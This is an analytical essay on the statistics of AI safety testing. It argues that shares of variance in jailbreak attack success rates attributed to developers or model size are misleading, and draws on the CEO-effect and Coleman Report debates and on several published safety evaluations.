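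Failure First's use of the raw share is ordinary practice. When Kroes and Finley searched a psychology database for publications from 2019 and 2020, they found 454 that mentioned eta-squared and 18 that mentioned omega-squared. Some AI safety researchers also check the corrected figure. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three models on safety-related benchmarks under many combinations of prompt and settings, and reported raw shares with omega-squared as a check. With 108 scores per benchmark, three meaningless model labels would account for only about 2% of the variance by chance. They still warn that the model's share depends on which three models they chose, which no correction for chance can fix.

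### The dispute over the CEO effect

Management researchers have argued over the same problem. Since the 1970s, they have partitioned the variance in company profits among the calendar year, the industry, the firm and its chief executive officer (CEO). They call the CEO's share the "CEO effect". In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) report that earlier estimates for US companies ranged from 8.7% to 31.6%. Two ways of analysing the same 108 firms gave very different estimates, 13.4% and 30.4%.

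Most CEOs stay for only a few years, so each CEO's average is based on a handful of results, much like a developer's average in Report #164. Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that the standard method therefore counts luck as part of the CEO's effect. The worry, as Carrier Management (2015) explains, is that a lucky event early in a short tenure may not be balanced by an unlucky one, in which case the CEO gets credit for results that any other leader would have had.

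Fitza tested this with random numbers. His real data contained 19,746 yearly results from 1,425 firms, and the CEO's share of the variance in return on assets (profit relative to a firm's assets) was 17.7%. He then replaced every result with a random number but kept the years, industries, firms and CEOs the same. The CEO's share should have been zero, but it averaged 13.3% over 100 such data sets. To be cautious, Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of the 90% confidence interval, from the original 17.7%, which left 3.9%. He concluded that the part of the CEO effect clearly distinguishable from chance was between 3.9% and 5.0%.

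Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis with 20,348 yearly results and 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms. They left out CEOs who served only one year, because a category with only one result fits that result perfectly. In random data, CEOs accounted for 11.0% of the variance, and including one-year CEOs raised this to about 13.0%, close to Fitza's figure.

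The formula for meaningless labels predicts the 11.0% almost exactly. If the analysis already includes a mean for each firm, adding one for each CEO uses another 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 degrees of freedom, and 2,228/20,347 is 10.95%. Fitza had therefore found a real artefact, and the formula gives its size without a simulation.

Quigley and Graffin objected to how Fitza used the random data, pointing out that adjusted R-squared already corrects for the number of categories. This correction reduced the CEO's share of the variance from 11.0% to zero on the random data. On the real data, the share fell from 18.0% to 13.0%, still far more than Fitza had attributed to the CEO.

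Fitza's subtraction removes too much because his random data consist entirely of noise. Real profits also vary with the year, the industry, the firm and perhaps the CEO, so less of their variance is noise that the CEO averages can pick up. In Quigley and Graffin's analysis, the four factors left 82.0% of the variance unexplained in the random data but only 44.4% in the real data. Multiplying the 11 points of chance by 44.4/82.0 gives about 6 points. Likewise, in Report #164, if the expected 55% were subtracted from 65.3%, the developer's share would be 10%, whereas epsilon-squared gives 23%.

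Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, a random-effects method that groups yearly results by CEO, CEOs by firm and firms by industry. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% on the real data and 0.1% on the random data. They argued that this method suits such data better, partly because the standard method's results depend on the order in which the analyst enters the factors. Entering CEOs first instead of last raised the share of variance attributed to them in the real data from 18.0% to 52.8%.

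However, Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not dealt with luck that coincides with a CEO's tenure. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became CEO of General Motors. They thought that such events would probably cancel out over many CEOs, since luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one. That argument is weak because the CEO effect is a variance. Luck may cancel out in the average performance of all CEOs, but luck that is unrelated to ability adds to the variance between CEOs.

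Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method he used. The random numbers in his first study had been independent of one another, and a multilevel model is good at removing that kind of noise. It can't separate the CEO's effect from luck that lasts for most of a tenure, because several good years in a row look the same whether they come from the CEO or from a product that a predecessor developed.

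The exchange settled the narrower statistical question but left the size of the CEO effect in dispute. Quigley and Graffin accept that earlier studies of this kind overstated the effect, and their results show that standard corrections remove independent noise. Quigley et al. (2021) describe growing evidence that the effect is "meaningfully large", but they cite only Quigley and Graffin's reply to Fitza for this.

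The uneven prompts in Report #164 can have an effect similar to lasting luck. If all of a developer's models happened to be tested with weak attacks, the result would appear as a difference between developers in epsilon-squared, a permutation test and a multilevel model.

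## What a developer's name stands for

Report #164 labelled each model by developer but did not measure safety training, which is one of many things that differ between developers. Even if a larger sample confirmed, after every correction for chance, that two-thirds of the variance in attack success rates (ASRs) is associated with the developer, it would be wrong to call that safety training's share.

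### What varies with the label

One of the 12 labels, Ollama, is software for running models from many organisations, not a developer. Failure First's table of providers with at least 50 results covers 2,201 graded responses, and 728 of them are listed under Ollama, far more than under any other name. Eta-squared is calculated as if the models behind those 728 responses came from one organisation with one approach to safety. If some of them are Llama or Mistral models, the analysis also splits Meta's or Mistral's safety training between two labels. The Ollama group's average residual was 0.0 points, about what one would expect from a mixture of developers. Sorting its models by their real developers could raise or lower the developer's share.

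The other labels have the opposite problem, because each covers too many things. A developer's models usually share much of their pre-training data and architecture. Both can affect ASR without any safety training, since a model can't reveal what it never learned, and one that is bad at following odd instructions may not understand a disguised request. The label also covers the refusal examples the developer trains on and the training method it uses, which are what Failure First is meant to measure.

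A model's settings can also affect its ASR. Many models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers for the network company Cisco. Against multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase or escalate over several messages, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an ASR 44.83 points lower with reasoning switched on than with it off. The gap between Anthropic and Nvidia in Report #164 is about 30 points, although the attacks were different, so the comparison is rough. Both Grok results come from the same model, so developer can't explain the difference and size probably can't either. Conley and Chang call their analysis comparative, not causal, but changing one setting is still better evidence than most comparisons between companies.

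A developer can also block harmful answers without changing the model, by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) or by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Conley and Chang say their results do not describe finished products with such additions. Tests run through the developer's own service may involve filters that are missing when the same model runs on a private machine. Routing services, which pass requests on to many developers' models, can add their own moderation. Adversa AI's *100 AI Models against IICL attack* found that failure rates across 17 vendors varied with the vendor, the reasoning mode and the release, but could not rule out moderation by the routing service as a cause.

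A developer's name also reflects when its models were released, and developers of newer models have had longer to train against published attacks. A company with mostly recent models in the sample would look safer than one with mostly old models, even if the two had always followed the same policy. Report #164 uses this kind of explanation for why OpenAI's ASR falls as its models get larger. Failure First says each generation received more safety training. If so, the apparent effect of size at OpenAI is an effect of training, but the project gives no data on the training.

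The uneven prompts in Report #164 vary with the developer's name but have nothing to do with the developer. Conley and Chang's results show how much the choice of attack can matter. Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 18.10% on single prompts and 73.35% in multi-turn attacks, while the ASR of Amazon's Nova Lite was 34.74 points lower in multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Gemini was more resistant than Nova Lite on single prompts but less resistant in multi-turn attacks.

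### A causal diagram

A causal diagram has a point for each factor and an arrow for each direct effect. The simplest useful one for jailbreak tests starts with a developer's resources:

resources → scale → ASR

resources → safety training → ASR

Money, staff and computing power let a company build larger models and carry out safety training. The arrow from scale to ASR stands for the effect of size alone. A larger model might be better at recognising a harmful request, which would lower ASR, or better at understanding a disguised one, which would raise it. The overall effect could be in either direction or zero.

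In a fuller diagram, resources affect pre-training data, which affects ASR. The company's attitude to risk affects both safety training and filters. Release date affects nearly everything, and the tester's choice of prompts affects ASR directly. The developer's name is a label with no arrows of its own, but it is correlated with resources, attitude, data, filters and, in this sample, prompts, so the developer's eta-squared includes the effects of all of them. It also includes part of the effect of scale, because some developers build larger models than others.

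Confounding occurs when a factor's association with an outcome arises partly from something else that varies with the factor. Suppose well-funded companies do more safety training and build larger models, and larger models resist attacks better. Comparing companies that do more and less safety training would then attribute some of the effect of model size to the training. The confounding path runs from safety training back to funding, then forward through model size to ASR.

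The sociologist James Coleman described the same problem in *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Coleman, 1966), a US government study of why pupils' test scores differ. Communities that care about education may pay more to attract well-qualified teachers, and their children may do better for other reasons. Teachers' qualifications would then be associated with test scores even if they had no effect. Coleman called such a variable a surrogate.

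A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its outcome, so it carries part of the cause's effect. Safety training mediates the effect of resources, because money can pay for safety training, which lowers ASR. Safety training may also mediate the effect of scale. If a company does more safety work on its largest model because that model is its flagship, then scale affects safety training, and building a larger model lowers ASR partly through the extra training.

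Adjusting for a variable means comparing cases that have the same value of it, usually by adding it to a regression. Whether this helps depends on the variable's place in the diagram and on the question.

| Adjusting for | Effect of safety training | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Removes confounding by resources | Removes confounding by resources |
| Scale | Blocks the path from resources through scale | Not applicable |
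| Safety training | Not applicable | Blocks the path from resources through training, but also removes any effect that scale has through training |
| Pre-training data | Removes differences due to data | Removes differences due to data, which may include part of what the analyst means by scale |
| Filters, reasoning mode and prompts | Removes differences that safety training did not cause | Removes differences that scale did not cause |
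| Developer | Leaves only differences between models from the same company, where safety training may hardly vary | Removes what a company's models have in common, but not extra training for its larger models |

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always improve an estimate. Coleman warned against adjusting for a variable that affects the outcome only through the factor under study. A company's safety budget might be such a variable if it affects ASR only by paying for safety training. Comparing companies with equal budgets would remove much of the useful variation in training, and any remaining confounding would distort the estimate more. Coleman also pointed out that adjusting for a badly measured variable removes only part of its influence, which matters here because some parameter counts are uncertain.

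Failure First adjusted only for model size and interpreted the remaining differences between companies as over- or under-investment in safety. This assumes that data, filters, release dates and prompts did not contribute to those differences.

### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

Report #164 subtracts the separate shares for developer and size from 100% and labels the remaining 33.6% "within-provider, within-scale". This subtraction works only when the two factors don't overlap.

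Another invented example shows what can go wrong. Developer P has one small model with an ASR of 20% and one large model with 10%. Developer Q has three small models with 50% each and one large model with 30%. The overall mean is 35%, and the total sum of squares is 1,550.

The developers' means are 15% and 45%, which gives a between-group sum of squares of 2 × 20² + 4 × 10² = 1,200, or 77.4% of the total. The means for small and large models are 42.5% and 20%, which gives 4 × 7.5² + 2 × 15² = 675, or 43.5% of the total. The two shares add up to 120.9%, so subtracting them from 100%, as Failure First did, leaves −20.9%.

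The shares overlap because Q has both the higher ASRs and a larger proportion of small models. The analyst therefore fits developer and size together, assuming the same gap between small and large models at each company. The best fit has a gap of 16 points. It predicts ASRs of 23% for P's small models and 7% for its large ones, and 49% and 33% for Q's. This leaves a sum of squares of 30 unexplained, so developer and size together explain 1,520, or 98.1% of the total.

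Statisticians have three standard ways to divide this up. With Type I sums of squares, the factors enter the model one at a time, and each gets credit for how much it improves the fit. If developer enters first, it gets 1,200 and size gets 320. If size enters first, it gets 675 and developer gets 845. With Type II, each factor gets only what it adds after the other one. With Type III, each gets only what it adds after both the other factor and the interaction. The interaction in this example is the difference between a 10-point gap at P and a 20-point gap at Q.

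| Method | Developer | Size | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 77.4% | 43.5% | – | 120.9% |
| Type I, developer first | 77.4% | 20.6% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Type I, size first | 54.5% | 43.5% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Type II | 54.5% | 20.6% | 1.9% | 77.1% |
| Type III | 48.4% | 17.4% | 1.9% | 67.7% |

(Some rows differ slightly from their sums because of rounding.)

Developer explains nearly four times as much variance as size or only a quarter more, depending on which is entered first, even though the six attack success rates are the same. All the methods would agree if each company had released equal numbers of small and large models.

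Commonality analysis avoids choosing an order by reporting the overlap separately. In this example, 54.5% of the variance is unique to developer, 20.6% is unique to size, and 22.9% is common to both. Reporting the overlap is more honest than giving a single split because it shows how much of the result is ambiguous, but it doesn't help decide which factor is responsible for the overlap. The overlap can also be negative. In the earlier example with developers A, B and C, size explained 8.6% alone and 14.3% after developer, so the overlap was −5.7%. A negative overlap means that each factor was masking part of the other's association with ASR.

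Another method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. It uses the rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. Developer's share would be 66.0%, the average of 77.4% and 54.5%, and size's share would be 32.1%. Shapley shares are never negative, and they add up to what the factors explain together. But with two factors, the method gives half of the overlap to each, whatever the causes are.

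The Shapley method can assign variance to a factor that has no effect. Suppose safety training explains 80% of the variance in ASR and luck explains the rest. Size has no effect, but it has a correlation of 0.5 with safety training. Size alone would then explain 0.5² × 80% = 20% of the variance, and it would add nothing once safety training was included. The Shapley method would average the two and give size 10%. It can also assign too little to a real cause, because a cause that works entirely through a mediator has to split its share with the mediator.

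None of these divisions is available for Report #164, because Failure First published the share for size alone but not the share that size adds after developer. That share could be anything from zero to 34.7%, which is all the variance that developer leaves unexplained. The remainder of 33.6% would be correct only if size added exactly 1.1 points. Failure First also lists variation across model sizes as one source of this remainder, which is hard to reconcile with the label "within-scale".

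The project published ASRs by size for eight models, three each from OpenAI and Nvidia and two from Mistral. If ASR had to change by the same amount with each doubling of size at all three companies, size would explain only about 0.7% of the variation within them, because ASR falls by about 6 points per doubling at OpenAI and rises by about 7 at Mistral, and these nearly cancel. If each company could have its own slope, size would explain about 80%, but three slopes fitted to so few models would explain about 60% by chance. The eight models therefore aren't enough to establish whether size matters within developers, and the five or more developers with a single model can't add evidence because they offer no comparison between sizes.

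### The Coleman Report

Education researchers had this argument in the 1960s. Congress had asked for a survey of unequal opportunity in schools, and Coleman's team used the data to estimate how far school facilities, curriculum, teachers and fellow pupils accounted for differences in achievement. In a retrospective, Gamoran and Long (2006) report that all the school factors together accounted for 8% of the variance in ninth-graders' verbal scores. A model that also included family background and a measure of the pupil's attitude accounted for 38%. Many people concluded that families matter and schools don't.

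Coleman entered family background first and then measured what schools added, because a child's background comes before any influence of the school in the causal order. Coleman saw less reason to put one school factor before another, and warned that factors entered earlier can explain more of the variance.

Bowles and Levin (1968), in *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, challenged the finding that school spending and facilities had little to do with achievement. They objected to poor measures of school resources, inadequate adjustment for social background, and statistical methods unsuited to such closely related explanatory variables. Good schools tended to have pupils from advantaged homes, so either could be credited with much of the variance in achievement.

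Cain and Watts (1968), in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, made the point with imaginary schools on wheels. In their example, a pupil's result is

y = 1 + x₁ + 2x₂ + u,

where x₁ is school quality, x₂ is background and u is everything else. All three have a variance of 1, and u is unrelated to the other two. Moving the schools around changes only the correlation between school quality and background, ρ. The variance of y is then 6 + 4ρ. School quality explains (1 + 2ρ)²/(6 + 4ρ) of it when entered first and (1 − ρ²)/(6 + 4ρ) when entered after background.

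| Correlation between school quality and background | School's share if entered first | School's share if entered last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.9 | 81.7% | 2.0% |

A better school raises results by the same amount in every row. With a correlation of 0.9 and background entered first, background explains 87.6% of the variance and school quality explains 2.0%, a ratio of 44. That isn't far from Failure First's 57.5, although one unit of background has only twice the effect of one unit of school quality.

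Cain and Watts thought it was pointless to argue about the order in which variables are entered until someone specified a causal model. They doubted, for example, that a school's surroundings come before its quality, because families who care about education may move to be near a good school. A similar doubt applies to AI companies. A company exists before its models and decides how large to make them, which is a reason to enter developer first. But the analysis would then attribute every difference between companies to developer and none to size, even if some companies had lower ASRs purely because their models were larger.

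They also objected to treating a school's region, or whether it was urban or rural, as a cause. Being in the South can affect a pupil's scores only through specific things that differ there, such as family circumstances and the quality of schools. If the analyst measures those things badly, the analysis attributes their effects to location. A developer's name is the same kind of variable, and Report #164 has no measure of safety training at all.

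The critics were right about the method, but Coleman's main finding held up fairly well. Gamoran and Long report that later researchers still found little effect of school resources when they changed the order of the variables or used regression coefficients instead of shares of variance. Morgan and Jung, in *Still No Effect of Resources, Even in the New Gilded Age?*, found very weak associations between spending and test scores for pupils due to finish high school in 2004. Failure First could likewise be right about safety training, even though its variance shares don't show that it is.

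The popular version of Coleman's finding, that schools make no difference, held up less well. *Family background and school effects on student achievement* reanalysed his data with multilevel models and found considerable differences in achievement between schools, though it describes its estimates as correlational. Gamoran and Long also cite a randomised experiment in Tennessee, which found that smaller classes raised test scores in the early grades.

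Later researchers often gave each school its own term in the regression, called a fixed effect, as Report #164 does with developers. A fixed effect includes everything stable about a school, measured or not. Gamoran and Long explain that such models can show that some schools are more productive than others, but not which qualities make them so. Attempts to trace the differences to measured characteristics have mostly failed. The same is true of teachers, whose effects are large but mostly unexplained by measured characteristics. If safety training is like teaching, we could find a large, real developer effect and still learn very little about what to copy.

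### What a buyer can use

The developer's share may still be useful to buyers, despite much of this criticism. A buyer can't order a quantity of safety training, but picks a company and gets its data, training and filters as one package. It may therefore not matter to the buyer which of these causes the safety behaviour.

This justifies using a developer's record as a predictor if the record describes what the buyer will get. The tests need to use the same prompts for every company, and the buyer needs to use the model with a service and settings similar to those tested. Report #164 doesn't use the same prompts for every company, and its table wrongly implies that people can buy a model from "Ollama" as they would from a developer.

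Buyers also choose a particular model, and Failure First's Report #231 found gaps of 20 to 40 points between models from the same company, so a good test of that model is more useful than the company's average. The average is most useful for a new, untested model, but even then it deserves limited weight. If the intraclass correlation is 0.25, as the data in Report #164 suggest, and the company has two earlier models with reliable results, the best guess for the new model is only 40% of the way from the overall mean to the company's average.

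The reply doesn't help a developer deciding what to spend on safety training, or a regulator deciding whether to require more of it, because they would be changing only one part of the package. If the companies with the lowest ASRs owe them mainly to filters, more safety training at the other companies could leave most of the gap in place.

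## Why a share of variance is not the size of an effect

A factor's share of variance depends not only on its effect but also on how widely it varies in the sample and how much everything else varies. The share therefore does not measure how many percentage points a change in safety training or model size would take off attack success rates (ASRs).

### From a slope to a share

For a straight line the relation is simple. Write b for the slope, x for a model's size in doublings and x̄ for the average size. The line's prediction for a model differs from the overall mean by b(x − x̄), so the line explains a sum of squares of b²Σ(x − x̄)². Dividing by the total sum of squares gives

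R² = b² × (variance of size) / (variance of ASR).

The variance of ASR equals b² times the variance of size, plus the variance from everything else. The same slope b can therefore produce almost any share of the variance. Suppose each doubling of size lowers ASR by 3 points and the sampled sizes are spread evenly over their range. In the last two columns, the standard deviation of ASR from everything else is 15 points and 5 points, respectively.

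| Sizes sampled (billions) | Doublings | Change in ASR, smallest to largest | Size's share (15 points) | Size's share (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1 | −3 points | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 8 to 64 | 3 | −9 points | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| 8 to 512 | 6 | −18 points | 10.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 to 512 | 9 | −27 points | 21.3% | 70.8% |

A factor's share of variance shrinks when the sample covers only a narrow range of that factor. Statisticians call this range restriction. Published safety scores show how much it can matter. *When No Benchmark Exists* scores two model families from 0 to 100 on 36 Norwegian test scenarios, where higher is safer.

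| Family | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borealis | 4.6 | 27.9 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.8 | 13.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 |

Across all eight models, a linear fit on the logarithm of size accounts for 89% of the variance (R-squared), and family accounts for 5% (eta-squared). With only the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, size accounts for 8% and family for 92%. Yet the average gap between the families barely changes, from 7.0 to 6.5 points. Size's share falls partly because the range of sizes is narrower and partly because the curve flattens. Borealis gains about 12 points per doubling between 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only about 1 point per doubling between 12 and 27 billion. The smallest models may also score badly because they are incompetent.

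The developer's share depends on the sample in the same way. Failure First's *Report #164* left out the uncensored Granite model, whose ASR was 100%. Suppose the other 21 ASRs have a standard deviation of 15 points, which fits the published slope and correlation if the model sizes are spread fairly evenly. Adding Granite as a thirteenth provider would then have raised the developer's share from 65% to about 84%, with the other 12 providers unchanged.

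### What the published slope allows

Failure First estimates a fall of 0.6 points per doubling of model size and calls it negligible. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +2.1 points per doubling, which would mean anything from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 19 between the smallest and largest models.

A fall of 30 points would be as large as the gap between Nvidia's mean ASR and Anthropic's. Nothing in the data favours this extreme value, but the sample can't rule it out, so it can't show that scale doesn't matter. The real uncertainty may be greater, because the interval is calculated as if the 21 models were independent, and models from the same developer are often similar.

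R-squared has a confidence interval too. The usual method transforms the correlation r into ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], calculates an interval using a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and converts its ends back to correlations. With r = −0.107 and 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.515 to 0.340, so the interval for R-squared runs from zero to about 0.27.

This makes size's share of the variance, the denominator in the ratio of 57.5, unstable. If size's share were 0.27, the ratio would be about 2.5, even with the developer's share at its published value. If the developer's share were corrected for chance, size's share could be the larger of the two.

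Squaring also makes the contrast look bigger. A ratio of 57.5 between variances is a ratio of 7.6 between standard deviations, which are measured in points. If the standard deviation of the ASRs is 15 points, the standard deviation of the developers' means is about 12 points and that of the line's predictions is 1.6.

### Guessed model sizes

The analyst knows each model's label but has to guess some of the parameter counts, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Failure First's *Report #179*, which uses the same database, puts GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini at about 8 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30 billion, and lists among its limitations that several counts are estimates.

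Random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted line, which statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the recorded size is the true size plus an error that is unrelated to the true size and to ASR. The errors widen the spread of recorded sizes without adding anything to their covariance with ASR. Both the slope and R-squared then shrink, on average, by the factor

λ = (variance of true size) / (variance of true size + variance of errors).

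If the model sizes in Report #164 are spread evenly over nine doublings, and a third of them are guesses that are typically off by two doublings (a factor of four), λ is about 0.84, so a true share of 1.3% would appear as 1.1%. Random guessing errors therefore probably don't explain why size's share is so small. In a sample covering only three doublings, the same guesses would lower λ to 0.36, and size's measured share would be almost two-thirds below its true share.

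Errors that run in one direction could distort the estimate more. Outsiders who guess a model's size from its price, speed or quality may make the same mistake about every model from one company. Google and Anthropic have the lowest ASRs among the ranked developers in Report #164. If their closed models are larger than the recorded sizes, ASR falls more steeply with size than the fitted line does, and if they are smaller, it falls less steeply.

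Noise in ASR, such as sampling error from a small number of responses, leaves the slope correct on average but increases the variance of ASR, which lowers the share attributed to size.

### Percentages, log-odds and single answers

ASR can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a model at 5% can improve by at most 5 points, while a model at 50% can improve by up to 50. Many statisticians therefore analyse the log-odds, ln[ASR/(1 − ASR)], which has no lower or upper limit. This change alters the variance shares, as another invented example shows.

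| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 5% (log-odds −2.94) | 1% (−4.60) |
| Developer Q | 50% (0) | 40% (−0.41) |

When results are measured in percentages, developer explains 96.8% of the variance and size explains 2.7%, a ratio of 36. In log-odds, the shares are 89.8% and 7.5%, a ratio of 12. Size seems to matter more at Q in percentage points (10, against 4 at P) but more at P in log-odds (1.65, against 0.41 at Q). Percentage points are useful for working out how many more harmful answers a model will give, while log-odds better reflect that P's large model lets through only a fifth as many attacks as its small one.

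Log-odds also cause a problem when a model never complies. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model complied with none of its 21 prompts in Report #164, so its log-odds are minus infinity. An analyst can avoid this by adding a small number to both the successes and the failures, but the result depends on the number, since adding 0.5 gives −3.8 and adding 0.1 gives −5.4. With so few models, that choice could noticeably change the shares of variance.

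A test can also push every model's score towards a floor. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, one model, the auditor, plays the user and probes the model under test for failures. With the strongest auditor, all the models with intact safety training score so low that their scores barely differ, which leaves little variance for any property of those models to explain.

The share of variance also depends on whether each data point is a single answer or an average. Suppose half of the answers come from a model with an ASR of 40% and half from a model with an ASR of 60%. Each answer is a success or a failure, and the overall rate is 50%, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each model's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, so the difference between models accounts for 0.1²/0.25, or 4%, of the variance. If the analyst first averages each model's answers, the same 20-point difference accounts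 for 100% of the variance.

### A share of 0.5% and a range of 47.5 points

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) partitioned the variance of individual answers. A scaffold is software that organises how a model works on a task, for example by giving it tools or splitting the task up. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

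Each model answered in four ways. In the first, it received the question directly. In the second, called ReAct, it worked through a loop of reasoning and simple tool use. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy revised it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe.

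The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The average safety rates were 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The differences between those averages would account for only about 0.4% of the variance, because individual yes-or-no answers vary so much under every scaffold. Yet map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions than direct questioning did, which few companies would consider negligible.

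Some combinations moved much further. On the truthfulness benchmark, map-reduce lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 37.8 points compared with direct questions, and the critic raised it by 9.7, a range of 47.5 points. Part of the fall is a measurement problem, because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, restoring the options recovered about two-thirds of DeepSeek's loss. The scaffold still caused the change in score, but DeepSeek's truthfulness may have changed less than its score did.

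Gringras also calculated the scaffold's share separately for each model. Each range below is the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold on the same benchmark.

| Model | Scaffold's share | Average range (points) | Largest range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.1% | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.2% | 17.3 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 16.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 14.0 | 23.9 |
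| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.1% | 13.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 0.1% | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Opus and Mistral have almost the same ranges, but the scaffold's share of variance is about 12 times as large for Opus. Effects in opposite directions on different benchmarks can cancel out in a model's average. This probably happened more with Mistral, since map-reduce lowered its overall safety rate by only 6.1 points, compared with 15.5 for Opus.

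The six models came from six companies, so the model's share of the variance in this experiment is also the developer's share. That share is 1.5%, yet overall safety rates ranged from 66.8% for DeepSeek to 80.5% for Opus among the five models with results on all four benchmarks. In Report #164, the developer's share was 65.3%. The four benchmarks don't measure jailbreaks, but much of the gap between the two shares would probably exist even if they did, because Failure First averaged each model's responses before partitioning the variance.

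Gringras warns that the scaffold's small share of variance doesn't mean scaffolds are safe, and recommends reporting results for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Failure First drew the opposite kind of conclusion from model size's small share.

### Shares that leave out the other factors

Partial eta-squared makes studies even harder to compare, because it divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual sum of squares, leaving out the other factors.

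*When No Benchmark Exists* reports this measure for Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each size came in an ordinary version and an "abliterated" one, altered to remove its refusals. The researchers also varied the size of the auditor and of the judge that graded the conversations, and ran each combination ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. They calculated the tested model's share of variance for all six models together, for the three ordinary ones and for the three abliterated ones.

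| Models in the analysis | How they differ | Partial share (95% interval) | Ordinary share if the factors did not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | size and refusals | 0.518 (0.41 to 0.62) | 38% |
| Three abliterated | size | 0.771 (0.69 to 0.85) | 60% |
| Three ordinary | size | 0.859 (0.81 to 0.90) | 50% |

A partial share of 0.859 means that the tested model's sum of squares is about six times the residual, not that the tested model explains 85.9% of the variance. The two groups of three even change order in the last column, which also takes the auditor and the judge into account.

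Adding abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, to the three ordinary ones makes the sample more varied in safety, yet the partial share of variance falls from 0.859 to 0.518. This is probably because the residual grows. A stronger auditor lowers the scores of ordinary models but hardly affects the abliterated ones, which are already near the minimum score. The analysis assumes that each auditor has the same effect on every model, so it counts this difference as residual variance.

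Each group of three models comes from one developer, and the models in it differ mainly in size. Comparing developer with size using either group's runs would therefore give developer a share of zero and size a very large one. We could learn as little about developers in general from that result as we can about size from Report #164.

Li and colleagues had the same problem in reverse in *SafetyRepro*, because their three models were so similar, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They compared the model's share of the variance with the combined share for three features of the test: the prompt template, the randomness setting and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

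| Benchmark | Model's share | Test set-up's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% | 3.8 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 14.9 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 25.4% | 18.7% | 0.7 |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 9.3% | 22.2% | 2.4 |

The ratio of 14.9 for ToxiGen doesn't mean that changing the set-up matters 15 times as much as changing the model. The three models' average scores lie between 76% and 81%, so the variance attributed to the model, which is the ratio's denominator, is small. Resampling the set-ups gives a range of 3.2 to 249.2 for the ratio, and using Type III instead of Type II sums of squares reduces it to 4.3. Interactions account for another 41% to 54% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a rough indication of direction. The ratio of 57.5 in Report #164 has an even smaller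 denominator, and Failure First gives no range for it.

### What variance shares are good for

Variance shares are useful for finding what makes a test unreliable. Testers control the prompts, the judge and the settings, so they can try every combination and see which choice spreads the results most. When *When No Benchmark Exists* added a much stronger model as auditor and judge, the auditor's partial share rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and the judge's fell from 0.25 to 0.18. The paper argues that much of the judge's share reflects strictness, which largely cancels when one judge grades both models in a comparison. Differences between auditors don't cancel this way, so the choice of auditor deserves more care.

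The same kind of analysis helps testers decide how many times to repeat a test. For models with intact safety training, a scenario's score from one run differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and a score from nine runs differed by 0.9. The researchers conclude that ten runs make a score stable to within about one point. That is too optimistic, because the nine-run score uses nine of the ten runs in the average it is compared with. The 8.3-point gap implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5. Averaging over several scenarios would reduce the standard error further.

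Gringras used variance components to estimate how reliably an average over four scaffolds and four benchmarks separates one model from another. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a wide interval (0 to 0.879) because only five models had complete data. The largest source of unreliability was that different models did relatively well on different benchmarks. With eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability rises to 0.51, probably mostly because of the extra benchmarks.

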